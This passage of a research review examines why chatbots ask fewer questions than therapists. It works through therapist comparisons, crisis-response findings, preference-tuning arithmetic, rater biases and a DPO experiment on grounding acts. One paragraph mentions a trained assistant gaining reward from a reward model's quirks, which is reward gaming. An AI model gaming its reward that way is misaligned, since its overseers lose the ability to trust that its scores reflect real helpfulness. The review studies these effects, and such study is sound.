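| Making a suggestion | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Psychoeducation | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Reassurance | 0.2 | 1.6 |
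| Affirming something the client says or does | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The therapists' most common technique was asking for more detail, while the chatbots' was making a suggestion. As in BOLT, length affects the comparison. The chatbots wrote about 1,415 words on average and the therapists about 393, so the chatbots had more room for both suggestions and questions, yet they asked about half as many questions as the therapists.

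Therapists also read replies from ChatGPT, Pi and Replika without knowing which chatbot had written each one. They praised the chatbots for validating and reflecting the client's feelings, and several thought parts of the replies were close to what a therapist would write. They criticized the suggestions for coming too soon and not being specific to the client. One compared the directive tone with that of a trainee who wants to help. Another pointed out that the chatbots advised the first client although he had not said whether he had met his girlfriend last week or three years ago. About half objected when a chatbot mentioned social anxiety after two messages, because a client could hear it as a diagnosis.

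In the second scenario, which involved a crisis, the therapists found the chatbots not directive enough, the opposite of their earlier complaint. They said that when a client may be in danger, they ask bluntly whether the person has a plan and the means to carry it out, and they tell the person to call for help or go to an emergency department. The chatbots had given firm advice about a family quarrel, but here they made soft appeals such as "please don't do that". Only three of the seven gave a specific number to call. Gemini gave it before the client had mentioned suicidal thoughts, but Claude and a Character.ai chatbot took two messages after the disclosure to do so. A rule that assistants should ask more and direct less would fix only half of the problem, because in a crisis the therapists wanted both more questions and more direction.

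The counts are limited evidence because the client's messages followed a fixed script. Neither therapists nor chatbots could get answers to their questions and use them to give better advice. Therapists may also have asked again when a question went unanswered, which would raise their count.

The seven chatbots also differ in kind. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet are general assistants, Replika and Pi are companion products, and Character.ai and Chai let users talk to invented characters. An average over all seven does not describe any one of them well. Scholich and colleagues also note that companions and assistants have different purposes from a therapist.

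### From advice to comfort?

By early 2026, researchers were describing a different fault, which was that models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. *HEART* (2026) is a benchmark of 300 conversations in which someone seeks emotional support. For each one, three people and several models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrote the supporter's next message, and a classifier sorted the messages into 15 strategies. People used the strategies more evenly than the models did. The gap between the most and least used strategy was 60 percentage points for people and 71 to 80 for the model families.

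In direct comparisons, human raters preferred the model's reply 46.8% of the time and the person's 35.8%, despite the model's narrower range. The rest were ties. Models did less well in the 20 conversations where the seeker was angry or rejected help. There, people more often pointed out the tension or set a boundary, while models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked in other conversations.

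The set-up of *HEART* favours the conclusion that newer models have replaced advice with comfort. The system prompt told the models to act as supportive listeners, acknowledge feelings and write one to three sentences, which left little space for advice. The human writers had a similar length limit, but they were a mix of crowdworkers and clinicians, so the benchmark compares models with ordinary supporters more than with therapists.

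Comfort was also common in the older models. In BOLT, GPT-4 normalised clients' feelings in 45.5% of its turns, more than twice the therapists' rate. The chatbots of 2024 gave eight times as much reassurance as the therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study. Those therapists said that a chatbot validates the client and then quickly turns to suggestions. A three-sentence limit might cut off such a reply after the validation.

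A narrow set of habits need not come from preference tuning either. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* that models favour strategies they know well from pretraining. They worked with two models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their evidence concerns which strategies a model predicts reliably, so it does not separate the effect of pretraining from that of later training.

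Models seem quick to give advice compared with therapists, but cautious compared with people on an online forum. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared answers from four small or mid-priced models, among them GPT-4.1-nano and DeepSeek V3.2, with the online community's highest-rated replies to 11,565 posts from people seeking advice. The models mentioned warning signs about as often as the community did, but they hedged where people were blunt. When a woman wrote that her partner tracked her location and restricted her friendships, for example, the top human reply opened by calling it textbook abuse. The models also used the language of therapy at a fairly steady rate across topics, including practical ones where people rarely used it.

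Researchers could detect a real shift from advice to comfort by giving old and new models the same messages, using the same prompt and labels. None of these studies did this.

### Questions in newer models

Two studies from August 2026 count questions and advice in more recent models, and their results pull in different directions.

Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo (2026), in *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen*, tested four models on one crisis, in which a caregiver has just learned that a relative has dementia. GPT-4.1 played seven caregivers with different personalities, each of whom talked to all four models. GPT-5.4 then read the 28 conversations and counted how often the tested model began solving the problem before exploring the situation. The researchers also measured how much the tested model wrote relative to the caregiver, and its ratio of reflections to questions.

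| Model | Premature problem-solving per conversation | Adviser's words per caregiver's word | Reflections per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.00 | 1.84 | 1.79 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 1.88 | 0.27 |
| Mistral Medium | 4.29 | 3.26 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.71 | 1.79 | 0.85 |

All four models still sometimes offered solutions too early, but three did so once per conversation or less. Mistral Medium did so about four times as often and also wrote the most. Its ratio of reflections to questions means little, because the researchers could calculate it for only two of its seven conversations. The ratio is undefined when a model asks no questions, which suggests that Mistral Medium asked none in the other five.

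Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, asked nearly four questions for every reflection, whereas the high-quality sessions in BOLT had about 1.3 reflection labels for every question label. The comparison is rough because the two coding schemes differ, but by the standard of Motivational Interviewing, Claude asked too many questions for the number of reflections it gave. The GPT-5.4 auditor nevertheless gave Claude the highest score for crisis skills, 31 out of 36, and gave Mistral Medium the lowest, just under 20.

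The same auditor found no case of a model rushing past the caregiver's emotions. That fits what the therapists told Scholich and colleagues, which was that the models responded to the feeling but still moved to solutions before the situation was clear. The differences between DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-4.1 deserve little weight because the test used only seven simulated caregivers and a single model as auditor. The gap between these three and Mistral Medium is much larger.

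Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, found that models asked too many questions by the standard of human clinicians. They sorted therapists' turns by purpose, not grammar, into ten "moves" developed with clinical psychologists. "When the panic started, what did you notice first?" is an inquiry, but "Would a five-minute walk after dinner be realistic?" is action planning. To test the scheme, five licensed psychologists who had not designed it labelled transcripts. A model classifier agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another, and most closely on inquiry.

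The researchers first had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT 5.6 Terra and GLM 5.2 write the clinician's next turn in real sessions of CBT and related therapies. All three relied on questions more than the clinicians had. They often kept asking after the patient had said enough, when the clinician had moved on to something practical. They rarely explained how a problem works, and they continued exercises that the clinician had already begun.

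When the models instead led whole sessions with a simulated patient, GPT 5.6 Terra's rate of inquiry fell by nearly half, its rate of reflecting and validating tripled, and it did much more explaining and planning of next steps. Teaching a skill within the session almost disappeared, though the models had done this about as often as clinicians when a clinician led. So the strongest evidence that models ask too much comes from sessions in which a human therapist had set the pattern. People who bring a problem to an assistant provide no such pattern, and their conversations are closer to the sessions that the models led.

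This result differs from the earlier ones in several other ways. Clinicians helped to write the system prompt, so the models had better instructions than an ordinary user would give. The human therapists were speaking aloud and could respond to facial expressions and silences, while the models had only text. A CBT session is also meant to produce exercises and plans, so a long run of questions looks more excessive there than it would in Motivational Interviewing. Baldo and colleagues describe how models differ from clinicians but don't claim that the clinicians' mix is the correct one.

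Individual replies from recent models can also sound very much like a therapist's. In *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (2026), attempts to tell Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies from those of human therapists had a hit rate of 57% and a false-alarm rate of 51%, where equal rates would mean pure guessing. Because this test looks at single replies, it can't show whether a model asks questions too often or too rarely over a whole session.

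Baldo and colleagues suggest that the heavy questioning may result from RLHF and from training models as assistants, but they did not test this. Chiu and colleagues had used RLHF to explain why models ask too few questions. Because the RLHF explanation can fit either result equally well, it does not yet predict whether models will ask too many questions or too few.

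## Why might raters' comparisons favour an answer over a question?

Preference tuning can make a model favour either answers or questions, depending on which raters choose. The size of the change depends on the training, and even a mild preference among raters can make questions very rare.

### From a mild preference to a rare question

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons from 1952. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out the standard version. For two replies a and b to the same message, the chance that a rater prefers a is

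P(a beats b) = σ(r_a − r_b), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u))

Here r_a and r_b are the scores of the two replies, called rewards, and e is about 2.718. The function σ converts the gap between the scores into a probability, which is 50% when the scores are equal. If raters prefer an answer to a question 70% of the time, the answer's score is higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Training then looks for the model with the highest value of

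average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression x is the user's message and y is a reply. The tuned model writes y with probability π(y|x), and the starting model, usually the SFT version, writes it with probability π_ref(y|x). KL is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the tuned model's replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they diverge, and β sets the size of the penalty for diverging.

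At the best balance, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. This means that r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value for every reply, which rearranges to

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and exp(u) is e to the power u. The ideal tuned model therefore multiplies each starting probability by a factor that grows with the reward, then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. The larger β is, the less the rewards move the model from where it started. DPO has the same ideal model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives DPO's implicit reward as β · log(π/π_ref), which is this formula rearranged.

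Suppose the starting model asks a question in response to 20% of messages of some kind and answers the rest. The odds of a question are then 0.25 to 1. With a reward gap of 0.85 in favour of the answer, tuning multiplies these odds by exp(−0.85/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is about 0.18, and the ask rate falls from 20% to 4.4%. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 0.0002, and the ask rate falls to 0.005%, or roughly one message in 20,000. The table gives the ask rate after ideal tuning for this and two other preferences.

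| β | Raters prefer the answer 51% of the time | Raters prefer the answer 70% of the time | Raters prefer the question 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% | 9.7% | 36.8% |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 4.4% | 57.6% |
| 0.1 | 14.4% | 0.005% | 99.9% |

Without a penalty, even a 51% preference for answers would produce a model that never asks. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme case preference collapse and stress that it can happen even when the rewards match people's preferences exactly. The last column shows that the same arithmetic can also produce a model that asks almost every time.

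Sample replies from Bai and colleagues' tuned model include both offering solutions and asking questions, at poorly chosen times. When someone wrote that they felt depressed and asked what to do, the model recommended professional help, sleep, exercise and meditation, and asked nothing. When someone asked what to do if they no longer wished to live, it said that it didn't understand and asked them to clarify. One likely reason is that Bai and colleagues also trained the model to avoid harmful replies, and a request to clarify is unlikely to be judged harmful. The samples do not show how the model replied before tuning.

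Xiao and colleagues want a model's replies to match the spread of people's preferences, so if 30% preferred a question, the model would ask one 30% of the time. This goal is doubtful for questions. Suppose 30% of the people who send a certain message would like a question, but the model can't tell which ones. Always answering gives 70% of them what they want, while asking at random 30% of the time satisfies only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Suppressing questions is therefore harmful mainly if the 70% preference for answers is a poor guide to what would help.

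### Where training departs from the formula

Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. By the formula, the ask rate in the example would then fall to about one in 10^19, which no real training run could reach. The InstructGPT run lasted 256,000 episodes of one reply each. Even if every prompt were of the relevant kind, a model that asked once in 20,000 replies would produce only about 13 questions over that run, so training would have almost no questions left to suppress.

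Developers can also stop training early. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to give the assistant higher scores than the other did. The assistant had started to gain reward from that model's quirks. Stopping before this point limits how much training suppresses questions, but as Xiao and colleagues note, it doesn't change the target of the training.

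A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal mix of replies, which could make suppression worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in this case, with pass-or-fail rewards, a small β pushes the model towards a single acceptable reply instead of a spread of them. Preference rewards are graded, so the argument applies to them only loosely.

The comparisons are also less complete than the formula assumes. Raters can choose a question only if the model asks one. If a model asks 5% of the time and a rater sees two independent replies, fewer than 10% of the pairs set a question against an answer. Developers also discard close comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues dropped ties, and Bai and colleagues kept a comparison only if the rater expressed more than the weakest available preference. Suppose that 42% of raters prefer the answer, 18% prefer the question and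 40% see no difference. If the ties are dropped, the answer wins 70% of the remaining comparisons, although most raters did not prefer it.

Reward models can also score a disputed preference as if people agreed on it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of replies. Their preferences diverged on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. Standard reward models gave these pairs score gaps similar to those for pairs on which people agreed, even when trained on every individual vote instead of just the majority's. An underspecified prompt contributed to about a fifth of the disagreements that the researchers classified, so the problem affects messages that an assistant could reasonably answer with a question.

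### Judging a question before anyone replies to it

The best-known explanation for raters preferring answers is that they judge a single turn. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that raters who see only the conversation so far will struggle to tell how useful a question is, and may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. But raters can already see that a question leaves the user without an answer and makes them write another message.

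How much this distorts the choice depends on who wrote the message. In the earlier example, a request has three readings, and the most likely has a probability of 0.5. A rater judging a stranger's message may settle on that reading and find the answer to it entirely satisfactory, although it would be wrong for half of the people who send the message. A rater who wrote the message knows what it meant and will notice when the answer misses. But if this rater picks the question only when the answer misses, the question and the answer each win half of the comparisons, and the reward model learns to score them equally. Asking is still better on average if a correct answer has a value of 1 and an extra turn reduces that by 0.1, because asking first then has an average value of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for answering at once.

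The two labelling systems of 2022 resemble these two cases.

| | Ouyang and colleagues (OpenAI) | Bai and colleagues (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the message | Usually a customer | The rater |
| Guidance on asking | Good if the instruction is too confusing | Good if it draws out useful information, bad if irrelevant |
| What the rater saw | The prompt and four to nine replies | The conversation so far and two replies |
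| What followed a question | Nothing | The conversation continued, but only after the choice |

Neither company told raters simply to prefer advice. Ouyang and colleagues' instructions allowed requests for clarification and warned against rambling and against assuming context that the user had not given, which should count against a confident guess. But they also listed answering the question the user meant to ask, even if it was badly worded, as a form of helpfulness, which encourages a guess. These instructions come from the final evaluations, which put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Earlier in the project, the company had told the contractors producing the training data to put helpfulness first.

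The forms contractors filled in may have mattered as much as the instructions they were given. For each reply, contractors marked whether it failed to follow the instruction in the prompt, and a reply that only asks a question could easily look like a failure. They also had few chances to reward a clarifying question, since they labelled only about 8% of the reward model's prompts as ambiguous.

Anthropic's guidance was more favourable to questions. In detailed instructions linked from the main task, Anthropic told raters to credit a reply that either helped directly or drew out information that would make it easier to help later in the conversation. It also told them that someone with a difficult personal situation might need empathy and understanding, whereas someone with a practical request would want a concise reply without irrelevant questions, which is the same distinction people make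 when they complain about assistants.

The worked example on that page is less encouraging of questions. A user wants to know how to introduce a new dog to their cat. The instructions criticise an assistant that asks for a more detailed description of the pets, because it doesn't need that detail to begin helping, and praise one that recommends a slow, controlled introduction. The criticism is partly fair, but asking whether the cat had lived with dogs before might have been useful. The published excerpts contain no example of a good question.

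Anthropic asked raters to give a question credit for its later benefit, but they had to choose before they could see that benefit. A rater who chose the question then had to answer it. Most of the comparisons came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Anthropic paid them by the task, and Bai and colleagues note that this gave them a reason to keep conversations quick. Questions may have taken these workers more time as well as looking less helpful, though Bai and colleagues did not test whether the extra time affected their choices.

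In the closest thing to a direct test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues had a language model score replies to underspecified prompts out of 10. Replies that covered several readings averaged 8.48, and replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94. Among the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real requests, they found eight that were underspecified. One of the models asked the user to clarify in six of those eight cases, and it lost five times. Six cases is a very small sample, and the judge may have rated the questions lower for some reason other than the missing next turn, such as their length.

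A cleaner test would show people the same two responses, a question and an answer, first alone and then with the rest of each conversation. Zhang, Knox and Choi did not run this test. Their remedy accounts for the next turn, but it uses simulated users and breaks ties in favour of the direct answer.

### Raters without the problem or the expertise

Chiu and colleagues also suspected that raters know too little about therapy. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors who recognised sensitive content, wrote good replies to sensitive prompts and agreed with the researchers' rankings. None of these criteria concerned counselling or medicine. Bai and colleagues selected people for the quality and variety of their writing, reasoning that good writers would also be good judges. These raters wrote their own messages, but they were paid to think of topics and did not have to live with the consequences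 of the advice.

Whether raters' expertise should matter depends on their role. Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. If raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, they should think as the designers do. If they supply evidence about some fact, they need relevant knowledge, unless the fact is what the public thinks. If they have authority to decide how a system should behave, they should be a representative sample of the population.

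Ouyang and colleagues' system mixes these roles. Screening contractors for agreement with researchers suits the first role. But for borderline cases, Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to consider which reply they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which depends on personal taste. A contractor's taste is a reasonable guide when the request is about a broken spreadsheet, but whether a question would help the person who wrote about the lost promotion is partly a matter of fact. A therapist can judge that better than someone imagining being a customer.

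The instructions listed therapy, along with medical and legal advice, as a high-stakes domain in which raters should not favour a more helpful reply if it was slightly less truthful or safe. This rule guards against dangerous advice but does little about harmless advice that comes too soon, such as "Keep a fixed bedtime".

There is little evidence that untrained raters caused the shortage of questions. The therapists in Scholich and colleagues' study objected to early suggestions, but lay raters did not judge the same replies. Untrained raters also wouldn't necessarily favour answers, since someone with no knowledge of therapy may still enjoy being asked about their day. To test the explanation, researchers would have to give therapists and lay raters the same pairs of replies and see whether the therapists chose the question more often.

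### Length and the look of completeness

A question is usually short, and a longer reply may look more helpful whatever it contains. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewriting answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as length, list formatting or vagueness. For each feature, the researchers used 100 pairs of answers to compare the choices of reward models and language-model judges with the majority choice of three people.

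The reward models scored the longer version higher about 60% of the time and the version with a list higher about 90% of the time. People also favoured lists, and the reward models differed from the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. But across all five features, the average correlation was slightly negative with people's choices (−0.12) and positive with the reward models' choices (+0.36). The reward models had learned preferences for these features that were stronger than people's, or opposite to them.

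Part of this bias probably came from uneven training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training set, when only one reply had a list, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model can learn from this to reward lists themselves, even if raters chose those replies for their content. The bias against short replies may therefore arise in the reward model, in which case retraining the raters would not remove it.

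Reward models also tended to prefer vague replies that touch on many points to specific ones, and they disagreed with people on more than half of such pairs. This preference would favour an assistant that covers every reading of a request in one long message over one that asks which reading is right. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues compared only versions of an answer, so a penalty for questions is an inference from their results.

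Length bias also varies between reward models. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report that the reward model FsfairX picked the better reply 95% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 78% when it was the shorter one. For INF, which has 70 billion parameters, the figures were 97% and 96%. Style did affect INF's choices more broadly, though. On a second benchmark, it picked the better reply 93% of the time when that reply had the more polished style, but only 52%, barely above chance, when the worse reply did.

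A reward model's bias toward longer replies can carry over to the assistant. When Shinoda and colleagues used the reward model FsfairX to choose the pairs for DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies became about 20% longer. When they added a length penalty to the reward, the replies became about 4% shorter instead. A longer reply can still contain a question, so these results don't show whether the assistant asked fewer questions.

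Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements between raters in one of Zhang, Wang and colleagues' samples and 44% in the other. In one example, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One reply lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Raters split over which was better, and neither reply focused on the obvious question of what the recipient usually wears.

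### Preferences formed on the spot

Raters may also have no settled preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days and made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters would be expected to repeat their choices at that rate if they had an 80% chance of picking their usual favourite each time.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found less stable ratings in PRISM, a dataset that uses a 100-point scale. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. This extreme case came from a set the researchers had selected for inconsistency. In about 20% of all 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, the two ratings differed by 15 points or more. The researchers accept that judgements are probably stable when one reply is clearly better. They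 expect less stability on matters such as emotional support, where people may form an opinion from whatever stands out at the time.

Random instability in raters' choices would push the split between answer and question towards 50:50, which would shrink the reward gap and so protect questions. Instability favours answers only if undecided raters rely on cues that answers tend to have. Suppose that 60% of raters hold a settled view and divide equally, while the other 40% pick the answer because it looks fuller. The answer then wins 70% of the time (0.3 + 0.4), the same preference as in the suppression example, even though the raters with a settled view are evenly split.

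Raters can also be consistent and still judge responses by different standards. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Someone who takes it to mean actionable will choose the bedtime tips over "What did your manager tell you about the decision?" Repeating the comparison would not reveal the difference, because each rater would make the same choice again.

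### Raters may simply want the answer

The preference for answers need not be a mistake, though all of these explanations treat it as one. Many users want an answer at once, and Anthropic assumed so for practical requests in its instructions. Asking also has drawbacks, which cancelled out the benefit in the product-search test by Ta and colleagues. If 70% of users prefer an answer and the model cannot tell which ones do, answering is the right policy, and preference tuning has worked as intended.

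Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute most disagreements between raters to differences in taste rather than errors. A preference for the quick answer therefore deserves to be taken seriously, and so does a preference for being asked a question. However, a reward model that follows the majority gives little weight to people who would rather be asked.

Raters may also judge a reply differently on first reading than after seeing the whole conversation. Clarifying questions left Zheng and colleagues' participants more satisfied, which counts against the idea that people generally dislike being asked. If raters want immediate answers, they should still choose them after seeing both conversations to the end, but if judging only the first reply misleads them, some should switch to the question.

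A reward model can go wrong by applying raters' real preferences to a different kind of message. Raters who wanted writing tasks and summaries done without questions were probably right. But only 3.9% of the prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' reward-model test set asked for advice, and a reward model that learned from these raters would have had few examples to teach it that someone who can't sleep after losing a promotion might want something else.

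## Does question-asking fall when preference tuning is applied?

Raters' preferences can explain the shortage of questions only if models ask fewer questions after preference tuning. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, by Shaikh and colleagues, compares the same model before and after that stage and is still the most direct evidence.

### Replacing the expert's turns

The researchers took 100 conversations from each of three collections in which one person acts as an expert. In the first, crowdworkers who had completed a tutorial on emotional support helped people with a personal problem. In the second, teachers gave English lessons in a chatroom. In the third, crowdworkers tried to persuade someone to give money to a charity.

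For each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the real conversation up to that point and a brief instruction, such as to play a therapist, and the model wrote the next message. They then discarded that message and moved on to the expert's next turn in the real conversation. The model therefore always faced the same situation as the expert, but nobody answered its questions. GPT-4 labelled the expert's and the model's messages as follow-up questions, clarifying questions, acknowledgements or none of these. The table gives the percentage of turns with each label when GPT-3.5 was the model.

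| Conversations | Follow-up questions: human | GPT-3.5 | Clarifying questions: human | GPT-3.5 | Acknowledgements: human | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | 27.9 | 10.8 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 1.1 |
| Teaching | 12.0 | 11.6 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 5.7 |
| Persuasion | 8.2 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 6.1 | 1.8 |

Shaikh and colleagues found that the model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act, but the gap varied considerably. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions about as often as the teachers did. In emotional support, it asked well under half as many as the human supporters did. The researchers used only the emotional support conversations for their tests of training.

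### Agreement on when to ask

To measure whether the model and the human used an act at the same points, the researchers calculated a statistic called Cohen's κ (kappa):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of turns on which the two made the same choice, and p_e is the share on which they would have matched by chance, given how often each uses the act.

Suppose the supporter asks a follow-up question in 28 of 100 turns and the model does so in 20. If the model placed its questions at random, both would ask in about 6 turns and neither in about 58, so they would agree on roughly 63% of turns. If they actually agree on 70%, κ is (0.70 − 0.63) / (1 − 0.63), or about 0.19. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

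People also score well below a κ of 1 on this task. Shaikh and colleagues asked pairs of people who gave their job as therapist or wellbeing counsellor to write the next message at 50 points in the support conversations. Their κ was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.29 for acknowledgements. It was 0.48 for clarifying questions, but there were only four of those, so that figure means little. GPT-3.5 scored 0.12 for follow-up questions, about a third of the human level.

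### The training test

To test the effect of training, the researchers followed the published recipe for Zephyr, an open assistant built on the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral 7B. They first applied supervised fine-tuning to Mistral using UltraChat, a set of conversations, and saved ten copies of the model at equal intervals. They tested each copy on the support conversations and found no relation between the amount of supervised fine-tuning and κ.

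They then trained the SFT copy with the highest κ further using DPO, on preference pairs from the UltraFeedback collection, and again saved ten copies. This time κ fell as training went on. The correlation between the number of DPO steps and κ was −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.78 for clarifying questions and −0.89 for acknowledgements, an average of −0.79. All three correlations were significant at the 5% level.

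They also tested the Archangel models, versions of Llama 7B that other researchers had trained to compare methods of preference tuning. The preferences came from people, including the raters in Bai and colleagues' data. On average, grounding acts were 7.0% less frequent after tuning with PPO, the algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues used for RLHF, and 12.1% less frequent after DPO. Agreement with the human supporters fell much further, by 39.0% after PPO and 42.5% after DPO.

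These results suggest that preference tuning moves a model away from the way human supporters use grounding acts, and that this happens with more than one algorithm and more than one set of preferences. They don't show whether the model asks fewer questions, because the Archangel averages combine questions with acknowledgements, and the Mistral correlations measure agreement with human supporters rather than how often the model asks.

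### Fewer questions or worse timing?

Shaikh and colleagues report frequencies for one SFT version and one DPO version of Mistral. The last row of the table below can be calculated from the other rows because each message got only one label.

| Share of turns | Human supporters | Mistral after SFT | Mistral after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up questions | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Clarifying questions | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
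| Acknowledgements | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| None of these | 56.2% | 67.4% | 64.0% |

Follow-up questions became a fifth less common after DPO. Clarifying questions doubled, but they were so rare that, in a sample of at most about 1,100 supporter turns, this was a rise from about five messages to ten. Acknowledgements rose by more than follow-up questions fell, so the DPO version produced more grounding acts in total than the SFT version. According to the paper's abstract, training on preference data reduces grounding acts, which is true of the Archangel averages but not of this table.

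The drop in follow-up questions is also less certain than the rise in acknowledgements. Using the paper's error margins and treating the two versions as independent samples, I get a drop of 4.0 percentage points, plus or minus about 4.1, and a rise of 7.0 points, plus or minus about 5.3.

After DPO, the model's agreement with the supporters fell for both acts, with κ going from 0.18 to 0.15 for follow-up questions and from 0.27 to 0.19 for acknowledgements. For follow-up questions, this was probably because the model asked fewer of them, since their timing hardly changed. κ and the frequencies imply that about 45% of the model's follow-up questions came where the supporter had also asked one, both before and after DPO. (At the supporters' rate of asking, two people with the therapists' κ of 0.36 would coincide about 54% of the time.) For acknowledgements, agreement probably fell because the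 DPO version made more of them and a smaller share matched the supporter's, 27% compared with 37% before DPO by the same calculation.

These results do not show that the DPO version gave more advice, because Shaikh and colleagues did not count problem-solving replies. Such replies would mostly fall under "none of these", and that category shrank slightly after DPO. The experiment therefore gives some support to the part of the complaint about questions, but no direct support to the part about jumping to solutions.

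### How much does the test settle?

Most of the shortage existed before preference tuning began. After SFT, Mistral asked follow-up questions 7.9 points less often than the supporters. DPO added 4.0 points, about a third of the final gap. Shaikh and colleagues found no trend during SFT, but their first saved copy had already been through a tenth of that stage. If the model lost most of its questions in those early steps, or never asked many to begin with, the ten saved copies would not show it. A comparison with the base model would help, but the paper doesn't report one.

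The choice of starting point may have exaggerated the effect of DPO. The best of ten noisy scores is usually partly luck, so later scores were likely to be lower even if DPO had no effect. But this would cause one drop at the beginning, not a decline that continues from copy to copy.

The statistics come from a single training run. With ten copies, a correlation must be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, and the result for follow-up questions passed narrowly. The test also assumes that the ten copies are independent, but each was trained from the one before it. A second run with a different random seed would test the result better than the p-values do.

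The models are also small and old. The Mistral and Llama versions have 7 billion parameters each and date from around 2023, when developers seldom tried to train models to ask good questions. Some developers have done so since.

The paper's comparison of OpenAI models shows a more striking difference, but it is weaker evidence that preference tuning reduces question-asking. An instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained by an older procedure, asked follow-up questions in 29.4% of turns, about as often as the supporters. The chat version of GPT-3.5 did so in 10.8% and GPT-4 in 12.3%. OpenAI has not published the training data for these models, and it may differ at every stage, not only in preference tuning. OpenAI was also using RLHF for InstructGPT by 2022, so the instruction-following model may have gone through preference tuning too.

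### What the preference data favoured

Shaikh and colleagues searched the training data for questions to see where the fall might come from. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.35% of the rejected ones. (They also give 18.35% as the figure for UltraFeedback as a whole, so one of these numbers may be an error.) In UltraChat, the SFT data, the assistant asked a question in only 11.83% of samples. Neither stage gave the model many examples of asking questions, which may be why it already asked less than the supporters after SFT.

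These counts allow a rough estimate of how strong the preference was. Among pairs in which only one reply contained a question, that reply won 13.77 / (13.77 + 18.35), or 43%, of the time if no pair had questions in both replies, and less often if some did. Replies without a question therefore won at least 57% of these pairs.

A 57% preference would cut a 20% ask rate to about 16% with a strong penalty for change (β = 1) and to 1.4% with a weak one (β = 0.1), according to the previous section's formula for ideal tuning. Mistral's follow-up questions fell to 16.0%. The match with β = 1 is probably a coincidence, because the formula assumes the preference was measured on the same kind of message, and UltraFeedback does not consist of support conversations. Still, the mild preference in the data is easily large enough to account for the fall.

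The counts don't show that people dislike questions. An AI judge, not human raters, supplied UltraFeedback's preferences. The counts also include rhetorical questions and offers such as "Would you like more examples?" And a reply can lose for reasons unrelated to its question. If weaker models asked more questions, for instance, replies with questions would lose more often because of their lower quality. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of a model, one on the original pairs and the other on a version of them with the number of questions balanced between preferred and rejected replies. Shaikh and colleagues did not run this experiment or count questions in the human preference data behind the Archangel models.

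### Other traits, stage by stage

In 2026 several groups compared public versions of open models to see at which training stage a habit appears. None counted the models' questions, but their results show how far one can generalise from a single training pipeline.

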